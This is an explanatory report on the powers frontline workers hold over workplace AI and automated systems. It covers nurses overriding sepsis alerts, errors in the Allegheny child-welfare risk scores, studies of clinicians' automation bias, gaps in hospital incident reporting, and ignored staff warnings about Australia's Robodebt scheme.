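# Frontline workers' power over the AI systems they work beside

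## What power over an AI system at work means

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank patients by risk, plan drivers' routes, pace warehouse work and sort benefit claims. Frontline workers are the people who do this work or whose work the software directs, such as nurses, drivers, warehouse staff and caseworkers. They seldom choose the system and almost never build it. Laws, union contracts and employers' own policies give some of them power over it, ranging from a right to know that it exists to a say in whether the employer keeps it. Most of these powers predate AI and come from workplace safety, where workers have long sat on joint committees with managers, refused dangerous jobs and reported hazards (conditions that could hurt someone). Most of the strong evidence on how well such powers work therefore concerns physical safety, not software.

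Adam Hart, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Euronews (2025) reported that the hospital's protocol required Hart to give her a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. But Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

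This is Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss the case and said only that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. The alert may have been right about the sepsis. The problem was that a protocol turned the prediction into an order, and the order, as the charge nurse gave it, made no allowance for failing kidneys. Hart got his way by defying a superior within earshot of a doctor. Whether a nurse in that position has anything better to rely on depends on which powers the nurse holds.

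### Levels of power

| Power | What the worker can do | What the employer still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Learn that a system is in use and what it does | Everything else |
| Being consulted | Question the plan and object before the decision | Whether to take any notice |
| Reporting with protection | Raise a hazard without dismissal, discipline or other retaliation | Whether to investigate or fix it |
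| Overriding one output | Set the output aside in one case and use their own judgement | How the system handles the next case |
| Stopping the task | Decline to go on until someone has investigated | What to change afterwards |
| Sharing in the decision | Help to settle whether the employer deploys, changes or withdraws the system | Only what the arrangement leaves out |

The order runs from least control to most, but workers can have a higher level of control without the lower ones. A nurse may be free to override any alert without knowing how the system produces it, which makes that freedom much less valuable.

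Nurses at UC Davis Health in California were consulted about a patient monitoring device but did not share in the decision to use it. In 2023 the hospital introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the rollout. The nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond to an alert. By Beebe's account, managers had few clear answers. They suggested that the device could help catch haemorrhagic strokes early, but Beebe objected that slurred speech and poor balance appear well before any change in the signs it measured. The hospital went ahead, then dropped the BioButton after about a year, saying that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing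 monitoring. That outcome fits the nurses' doubts, but it doesn't prove that the talks changed anything, since the hospital gave its own pilot as the reason.

Another limit of overriding is that workers still have to spend time checking the system's output. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. (Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.) Mitchell can look at a patient and conclude that the alert was wrong, but by then he has lost time that would have gone to patients already known to be at high risk. To change that, nurses would need some power over the policy.

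### Three kinds of hazard

It also matters who could be hurt, and how. AI can contribute to physical harm to workers, as when a robot or a self-driving forklift hits someone. Software that allocates or monitors work can also harm workers through pace, stress and discipline. And AI can harm third parties, such as patients (including Hart's), benefit claimants and road users.

Sadowski's *You vs. the Robot Factory* (2025), funded by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), fits AI into the categories that safety specialists already use. Sadowski prefers the term "trained algorithm" to "artificial intelligence" because it describes a process (someone used a data set to create the software's behaviour), and separates the algorithm from the machine that carries it. Software has no physical substance, so on this view it cannot create a new "tangible" hazard, meaning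 a physical, chemical or biological one, but it can change the risk from existing hazards. For example, forklifts already ran into people before they had trained algorithms, and adding an algorithm changes how likely collisions are and the circumstances in which they happen. Software can, however, create psychosocial hazards directly, by changing how an employer organises work, what skills it takes and how people at work deal with each other.

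The framework then lists how a system can cause problems: poor data or methods, too much or too little trust in the output, mistrust between workers and managers, changes in skill and pace, and security or hardware failures. Any of these can contribute to any type of hazard. For example, a chatbot that assigns tasks has no physical parts, but it can still send a worker to a machine that injures them.

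Sadowski distinguishes "system-side" assessment, which examines the algorithm, from "hazard-side" assessment, which uses incident reports, air measurements, surveys and conversations with workers. Hazard-side assessment needs no expertise in AI. For example, a warehouse worker who knows nothing about machine vision can provide useful evidence by reporting that the forklifts now brake late.

Sadowski based the proposed framework on an informal literature review and talks with specialists. *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) summarises it for NIOSH, which Howard directs, but it does not necessarily represent the institute's official position. The framework deals with hazards to workers, so it does not cover Hart's patient. Its reasoning carries over easily enough, however, because the danger to the patient comes from the fluid that the alert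 prompts, which can fill the lungs, rather than from the alert itself.

The amount of evidence varies widely by type of hazard. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review led largely from NIOSH, screened about 20,000 titles and abstracts on AI and work and kept 216 sources. Of these, 99 dealt with stress, fatigue and more intense work, 93 with threats to workers' autonomy and voice, and only 27 with physical injury. These counts measure how much people have written about each hazard, not how dangerous it is. The lead author drew up the review's 14 categories before the search, which neither added nor removed any. The review did not cover harm to patients and the public.

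The review cites a strong correlation (0.717) across EU countries between businesses' adoption of AI and the rate of workplace accidents in 2021. Comparing countries cannot show that AI caused any of those accidents, because countries also differ in their industries and in how fully they record injuries.

Software that manages people has at least been covered by surveys of managers and workers. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a working paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, reports a survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six rich countries. About 74 per cent said their firm used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. In a US survey of 1,273 workers, 46 per cent of those whose employer monitored their productivity electronically "all the time" agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15 per cent of those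 whose productivity was never monitored electronically. The difference is large, but employers may be more likely to monitor jobs that were already rushed.

Karimova notes that much safety legislation centres on physical hazards. This is probably because lawmakers wrote it for factories, mines and building sites. An inspector can see an unguarded blade and measure a toxic fume, the employer controls both, and the person they injure is usually on the payroll. With a scheduling algorithm, the inspector has nothing to look at, and the strain it causes may build up over months. The ILO's 1981 safety convention does count mental as well as physical elements in its definition of health, and an Australian code of practice from 2024 names intrusive surveillance as a workplace hazard, but Karimova found very few national policies of that sort. Risks to third parties fit safety law worst, because much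 of it was written about danger to the worker, and a nurse who objects to an alert for a patient's sake is usually in no personal danger.

### Why workers know, and why they may keep quiet

Worker voice here means any way workers raise concerns and influence decisions, alone or through representatives. The argument for it starts from what workers can observe on the job. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, because much of it, such as how a patient walks or answers a question, never enters the record.

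Workers also see consequences that managers miss. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya now phones patients before a heart procedure, and the director of the unit credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital for 37 years, testified to the city council that nurses must still check its work. A manager who counts only the hours saved on calls will miss the time nurses spend checking.

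Working close to an AI system does not reveal all its faults. Obermeyer's research found racial bias in algorithms that hospitals use in patient care, and such a pattern may appear only across thousands of records, where no single nurse would notice it. So the argument from workers' closeness to the work is strongest for faults that show in individual cases.

Workers who speak up bear the consequences, while patients and colleagues get most of the benefit. They may lose their jobs, or the harm may be less definite. Beebe felt that managers saw the nurses' questions as resistance to technology. One expert in the same article warned that unvalidated tools create mistrust among clinicians, but would speak only anonymously for fear of professional repercussions.

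The standard terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Later economists applied the distinction to jobs, with trade unions as the main channel for voice. When a nurse resigns over a bad alert, the hospital loses what she knows and may never learn why she left. If she speaks up instead, someone there can use what she knows. She may also do neither and just follow the alert.

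*Hirschman and Voice*, a chapter on applying these ideas to employment, cautions that power needs closer scrutiny between employer and employee than between firm and customer. Economists commonly assume that firms will try to respond when customers' preferences change, but scholars of employment do not agree on a similar assumption about employers and their staff. A shop also usually has few ways to punish a customer who complains.

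### Noticing, reporting, acting

Voice can remove a hazard only if someone notices the hazard, someone reports it, and someone with authority acts. A right helps only if it strengthens whichever step is weak. Hart noticed the catheter and reported it at once. The third step failed because the person with authority over him insisted on the protocol. Protection from retaliation would have made his refusal safer for him, but it would not have helped the patient if the charge nurse had given the job to somebody else.

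Some figures on how these links hold in hospitals come from outside AI. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, checked whether hospitals had any record of harm events that an earlier review had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49 per cent of the 266 events, which occurred at 154 hospitals, appeared in no incident-reporting or surveillance system, and the investigators could not tell for another 16 per cent. The share missed can change, since the inspector general had put it at 86 per cent in 2012, according to TechTarget.

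HHS OIG found that in many cases staff did not think of the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Fear was not the main explanation, so a law against retaliation would do little about these cases. Follow-up was even weaker, as hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture and made improvements after fewer still. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals passed on only 5 of the 15 captured events that federal or state rules required them to report to outside authorities, though that sample is tiny. Still, a hospital that leaves most of its reports uninvestigated will not become much safer by collecting more of them.

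### Developers and deployers

With AI, the person who can act may not work for the same organisation as the frontline worker. The developer makes the system, and the deployer, usually the worker's employer, puts it to use. Sadowski divides the available remedies between the two. A deployer can change the work around the software, for instance by training staff or rewriting a protocol, while changes to the software itself fall to its developers, who most often work for an outside vendor. Hart's hospital could have exempted dialysis patients from the automatic fluids, but the software's developers would have had to make the alert take account of dialysis.

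Developers test their products before release, but only on the data and in the settings they have. Sadowski gives the example of a smart ventilation system trained in California's dry climate that malfunctions in humid Florida. Its cameras may fail to recognise workers who do not resemble the people in the training data, and its chemical sensors may foul with ordinary use, which a test on new sensors would not show. Schulte and colleagues report that AI systems may be especially prone to malfunction outside the contexts their makers designed them for. A hazard like the one Hart met arises from software and a local rule together, so a test of the software alone might not reveal it.

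Sepsis prediction shows how far the two settings can diverge. Hospitals across the United States adopted a model from Epic, a large health-software company, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic responds that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better. According to Scientific American, no single gatekeeper approves such tools the way regulators approve drugs, and hospitals often have to validate them on their own. Stanford and Mount Sinai have responded by building some of their own tools, which makes each both developer and deployer. Building tools in-house does not by itself give frontline workers a role. Stanford's data-science team began with doctors and no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected.

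Local knowledge can also mislead. Sadowski's list of conditions that a safety assessment might uncover includes workers overriding a system's unexplained behaviour when that behaviour is reducing a hazard. To use an override well, workers need to know why the system does what it does, and often only the developer can tell them. Little is known about how well any of these remedies works. Schulte and colleagues found proposed controls in fewer than half of the studies they reviewed, and almost none of those controls had been tested.

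Sadowski does see one way to influence vendors, who are sensitive to what buyers ask for. But the buyer is the employer. A nurse or forklift driver normally has no contract with the vendor, and a software fault they find may reach the people who can fix it only if the employer passes it on.

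## How workers notice an AI system's faults, and when they miss them

Researchers have directly measured how well workers notice an AI system's faults by watching people work with real or simulated AI and counting the errors they caught. Nearly all of this research concerns child protection and medicine, where the person at risk is a child or a patient rather than the worker, and most of the participants were doctors. The findings may not apply to drivers and warehouse staff, who often have less time and information to question an instruction.

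### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect deserves an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns county records on a family (earlier welfare cases, criminal justice, use of public benefits) into a risk score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home or receive another report. When the estimated risk of removal reached 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

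For a time, some scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and checked what they had done with the wrong ones. The researchers excluded calls that the county had to investigate by law and families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 referrals.

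Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and to around 30 per cent of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, the two rates would have been about the same. The investigators' findings suggest that the workers had good reasons for treating the cases differently. In that band, the county later provided services to more than half of the underrated families it investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

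Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. They sent investigators to 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, and to 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. So they were somewhat more sceptical of wrong labels than of labels in general, even though rejecting one required a supervisor's approval. Below the top band of scores, workers showed no clear pattern of correcting overestimates.

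The recalculated score is also a prediction, so a worker who departed from it was not necessarily mistaken. It could also reflect facts that changed after the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. Most of the wrong scores were close to the recalculated ones. Still, unlike a laboratory study, this one observed trained workers making real decisions about families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still hear the caller and open the underlying records, where the family's history was intact, and that they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. But the tool displayed only a score, and the researchers suggest that workers might have detected the glitch if it had also displayed the inputs. Apparently, workers corrected many individual cases without realising that the software was broken, so the next family could also get a wrong score.

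### Who corrects whose bias

Cheng and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same workers also changed the tool's effect on Black and white families. They concluded that the tool alone would have treated the two groups more unequally than the workers did. County staff then told the researchers that they had used unsuitable data files, in which some children's identifiers were wrong. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with files the county supplied, in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

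The main result, that workers using the tool treated Black and white children less unequally than the tool alone would have, held in the second analysis. Had the county investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk, it would have screened in 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool screened in 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers in the first analysis (51.0 against 46.5 per cent) but slightly less accurate in the second (48.4 against 50.4 per cent), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think it is possible to tell from the data which is better.

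The comparison slightly overstates the workers' effect, because the county never let the tool decide alone. The new files also show a gap of 7.8 points before the county began using the tool. It seems more accurate to say that workers kept the tool from widening the gap than that they narrowed it.

More recent evidence shows that a tool can also reduce unfairness in workers' own decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. This may be because workers had been judging these children against a stereotype, and the score gave them a better benchmark. So a disagreement between a worker and a tool is worth looking into, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

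### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In experiments with deliberately wrong advice, professionals have shown much more automation bias than the Allegheny workers did.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Real systems err far less often, and no patient depended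 on the answers, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often they do in clinics.

An AI system can also mislead people by flagging nothing. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them.

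Newer trials use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o advice. The other half could consult advice to which the researchers had added serious errors in three of the six cases. Mean scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9 per cent with the sound advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the difference on the other three must have been about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent did so, according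 to NEJM Clinician.

Workers also miss faults during routine checking. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, describes simulations in which 75 per cent of physicians missed an error in an AI draft they were using to reply to patients' messages. He attributes this to people being generally bad at watching for rare mistakes.

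In *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, an interview study, nurses said they treated AI output as a draft and checked it against other sources. They may well do so, but the physicians in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output critically and still followed bad advice, so people's accounts of their own vigilance are weak evidence of how many faults they catch.

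A hospital can get better results on average with an AI system even as its staff become worse at catching the system's mistakes. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. The same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. But faulty software can repeat an error across a whole hospital, whereas a human expert advises only a few colleagues.

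### Whether experience, explanations and warnings help

Experience helps, but not enough to rely on. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent correct when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, found that those at the higher of two training levels had much lower odds of automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09), but only 20 trainees took part. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training about AI did not prevent the problem, but the trial can't show whether the training reduced it, because every participant had taken the course.

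The evidence on explanations is more confusing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received advice in one of three formats. GPT-4, now an old model, generated the advice, including its errors.

| Format of advice | Change in accuracy against working alone | How often radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis |
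|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25 to 31 per cent |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63 to 80 per cent |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30 per cent |

The last column gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, because radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Their advantage may come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it set out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it didn't. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or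 equally wrong. The clearest result is that the list of five diagnoses made doctors more likely to adopt a wrong first suggestion, which is discouraging because the list resembles the way they are taught to reason.

Other work also gives little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer often kept their first diagnosis or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning afterwards did not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This makes sense if an explanation is only more text from the same source. The Allegheny workers had a better safeguard in records that did not pass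 through the tool.

Warnings look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, coloured according to the average rating that three LLMs from different families gave the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

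A light of this kind is a second opinion from other software. It should work best on errors that other models can recognise, and errors inserted by researchers may well be of that kind. The trial didn't test what happens when all the models miss the same error. The light would then stay green, and a physician who has come to trust it may check even less.

### Losing the skill to check

A worker usually needs to be able to do a task unaided to catch an AI system's wrong answer. Sánchez found only one study that measured directly whether routine AI use erodes that ability. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection aid. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the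 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

A six-point drop in three months is alarming if AI caused it, but the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. Nobody knows whether the loss lasts. In a randomised trial, the same kind of aid raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent while doctors were using it, so the danger is in cases where the aid is absent or wrong.

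Staff who never learned to work without AI could be even worse at noticing its faults. Joe-Ann Fergus, who heads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Cuffari (2026), in *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges*, that clinicians who lose their skills "cannot truly question the output", though this is a union leader's opinion rather than a measured result. De-Arteaga and colleagues were similarly unsure whether Allegheny call workers hired after the tool arrived would spot its errors as well as those hired before it had.

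### What hospital staff report

Staff reports give some idea of how much workers notice in ordinary practice. Pennsylvania has one of the world's largest collections. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 reports from the state's hospitals and clinics that year, 96 per cent of them about incidents that fell short of a "serious event". Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, looked for reports involving AI in a limited sample from the database, and the state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) published the findings. Very few reports described AI as a cause or contributing factor, though Taylor gave no percentage. In most of the reports that involved AI, it had helped, for example by detecting a finding on a scan that a person had overlooked.

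The rate of harm may be higher than this suggests. The Patient Safety Authority warns that staff may not know a device contains AI or may leave the product's name out of the report, and that a clinician who follows a bad recommendation may not discover the error until much later. MedStar lets staff mark an event as AI-related, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" and warns that they may blame something else.

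Sometimes an employer cannot tell which reports involve AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public health service and gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, which they use to draft notes and summarise patients' care. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found no reporting route specific to AI and no way to trace which notes a chatbot had written, so the department could not readily detect patterns in AI-related errors. After an early warning from the inspector general in January 2026, the department began work on letting staff report these errors through its existing system.

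Making reporting easy doesn't ensure that workers report faults. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Physicians at a large US hospital system could comment on each draft inside the app. They left 467 comments over 50,123 consultations, a rate of 0.93 per cent, and 415 of the 470 physicians left none. Some comments described serious faults, such as wrong doses and invented medical conditions. One physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments, almost a third, so the pattern of complaints partly reflects what that person happened to see.

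MedStar's own evaluations of AI scribes found several errors in each consultation. The products and methods may differ, but compared with that error rate, a comment rate below 1 per cent suggests that most errors go unreported. Dai and colleagues note that physicians may just correct the draft and move on. This protects the patient, but the hospital and the developer don't learn about the error.

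Counts of events may improve, as HIT Consultant reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, has opened a reporting route for AI, though an ECRI vice-president concedes that the effects of AI in healthcare are still unclear. *From model failure to system harm* points out that such counts rarely come with a reliable figure for how often people used the system. Ten reports could come from a dangerous tool that few people use or a safe one that many people use. The paper also proposes that each report name the product and version, what it produced, how the user responded and what happened next.

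### Faults that no single worker can see

Some faults are obvious to anyone in the right place. One Sunday night, a Pennsylvania nurse realised that her pager was receiving no alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She sent it a test page, then tested every other nurse's pager on the unit, and found that none worked. The failure affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. The pagers were ordinary equipment, not AI, but the case shows that one worker can discover a widespread fault when there is a quick way to test for it.

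Other faults appear only when someone pools many cases. Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, for example, before it had been independently evaluated. In an external evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, reported by Sánchez, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Its "area under the curve" was 0.63, which means it would rank a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

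Nurses could see the sepsis model's false alarms, but its missed cases were much harder to notice because no alert appeared. A nurse who recognises sepsis unaided has little reason to check whether the model should have alerted her first, and one who misses it may never learn that the model missed it too. During routine use, nobody recognised how poorly the model performed.

A small bias is even harder to notice. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 12 per cent of honest benefit claimants from one group and 9 per cent from another. A caseworker who handles 100 honest claimants from each group would see, on average, three more wrong flags in the first group, but chance alone will often shift that difference by four or more in either direction. Someone would need about 1,600 honest claimants from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard, and would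 have to know which flags were wrong.

Even a large bias can stay hidden if each output looks reasonable. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a hospital algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It used past spending to estimate illness, but less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation on data from 49,618 patients, selecting by a direct measure of illness instead raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A clinician who saw only one patient's score would have had nothing to compare it with.

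| Fault | What one worker sees | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output about a familiar case | A contradiction with other evidence | Access to that evidence and time to look |
| Broken workflow, such as a flood of notifications | The disruption itself | Knowing that the software has changed |
| Missing alert | Usually nothing | Comparing alerts with what happened to patients |
| Bias of a few percentage points | Outputs that each look plausible | Results for each group, over thousands of cases |
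| Slow drift, as patients or records change | Slightly more of the usual mistakes | Repeating the same measurement over time |

### When workers are good detectors

The Allegheny workers and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment both had evidence besides the AI's output, yet they performed very differently, so access to other evidence is not enough. One difference is that the call workers had information the score left out, including the call itself, while the radiologists and the supposed AI were judging the same image. The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly dealt with diagnosis, whereas people who predict human behaviour tend to distrust algorithms too much. The two studies also measured different things, so nobody can say which explanation is right.

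Workers seem most likely to catch a fault when it produces a visibly wrong result in a single case and they can easily check that result against something the AI did not supply. They also need to know the job well enough to do it unaided. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Sánchez suggests that clinicians form their own view before they look at the AI's, which is sensible, though the studies reviewed did not test it. Most of these conditions hold for a nurse who is treating a dialysis patient and can see the catheter, but few hold for a physician approving the fortieth AI-drafted message of the day.

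Even when individual workers miss a fault, their decisions may contain evidence of it. In Allegheny, call workers kept sending investigators to families whose displayed scores looked unremarkable, and those families often turned out to need services. If the county had pooled these disagreements while the glitch was active, it might have found the glitch sooner. Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often staff disagree with an AI system as a possible sign of trouble, though no one has yet shown that the measure works.

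## What happened when staff warned about automated systems

The call workers in Allegheny County apparently never realised that their software was broken, so they didn't warn anyone. In three other cases, people who worked with or near an automated system did warn about it, and official records show who heard them and what happened next. Australian welfare staff warned about Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme. British postmasters complained about Horizon, an accounting system. San Francisco firefighters reported that driverless taxis were getting in the way of emergency work.

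Only the taxis relied on AI. Robodebt and Horizon were conventional software, which followed rules people had written. They caused mainly financial and psychological harm, whereas the taxis created physical danger.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used income averaging to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The department took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and treated any amount above what the person had reported for a fortnight as undeclared income (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

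Suppose a cook earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the cook would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless the cook could prove otherwise, the department would demand money back.

Staff used to catch such mistakes. According to the Royal Commission, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers previously examined the file, talked to the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers. The new scheme left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier.

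Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process did not gather everything needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with her director and assistant director, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In July 2016 her department launched an online version meant to run with as little human involvement as possible.

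On 10 January 2017, with the scheme already under heavy public criticism, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, learned that a long-serving benefits worker had told a journalist about incorrect debts. A summary of the worker's claims listed specific faults, such as the system counting income twice after misidentifying an employer, and said that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients had already supplied. Within 15 minutes, Tudge had dictated comments for the journalist, none of which dealt with incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed the claims as "incorrect", but the department also saw a need for a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

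On 25 January the department's most senior official, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor emailed Campbell her concerns the same day. The Royal Commission found that Campbell's assurance was false and that she failed to engage with what Taylor and the whistleblower had said. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Community and Public Sector Union, which represented many of the staff, also wrote to ministers and executives from early 2017 and published open letters, but received little meaningful response.

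The scheme endangered staff as well as recipients. One worker told the Royal Commission that they had listened to suicide attempts over the phone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Why the warnings changed so little

Taylor's account could have shown executives how errors arose in individual files, but they already had reason to doubt the averaging method, so lack of information was not the main problem. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's analysis had found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand, though the summary doesn't give the size of the differences. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it.

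They had also promised the government large savings. The Royal Commission found that decision-makers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and that briefings to the minister in 2016 left out the staff's concerns. In the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), several officials described workplaces where colleagues treated criticism as a delay to the programme. These officials were under investigation, so they had a reason to blame the culture, but the Royal Commission blamed it too.

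Outside checks failed as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the Department of Social Services and the Department of Human Services later cited the report to defend the scheme. A tribunal had ruled in March that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The Department of Human Services did not appeal, but kept averaging.

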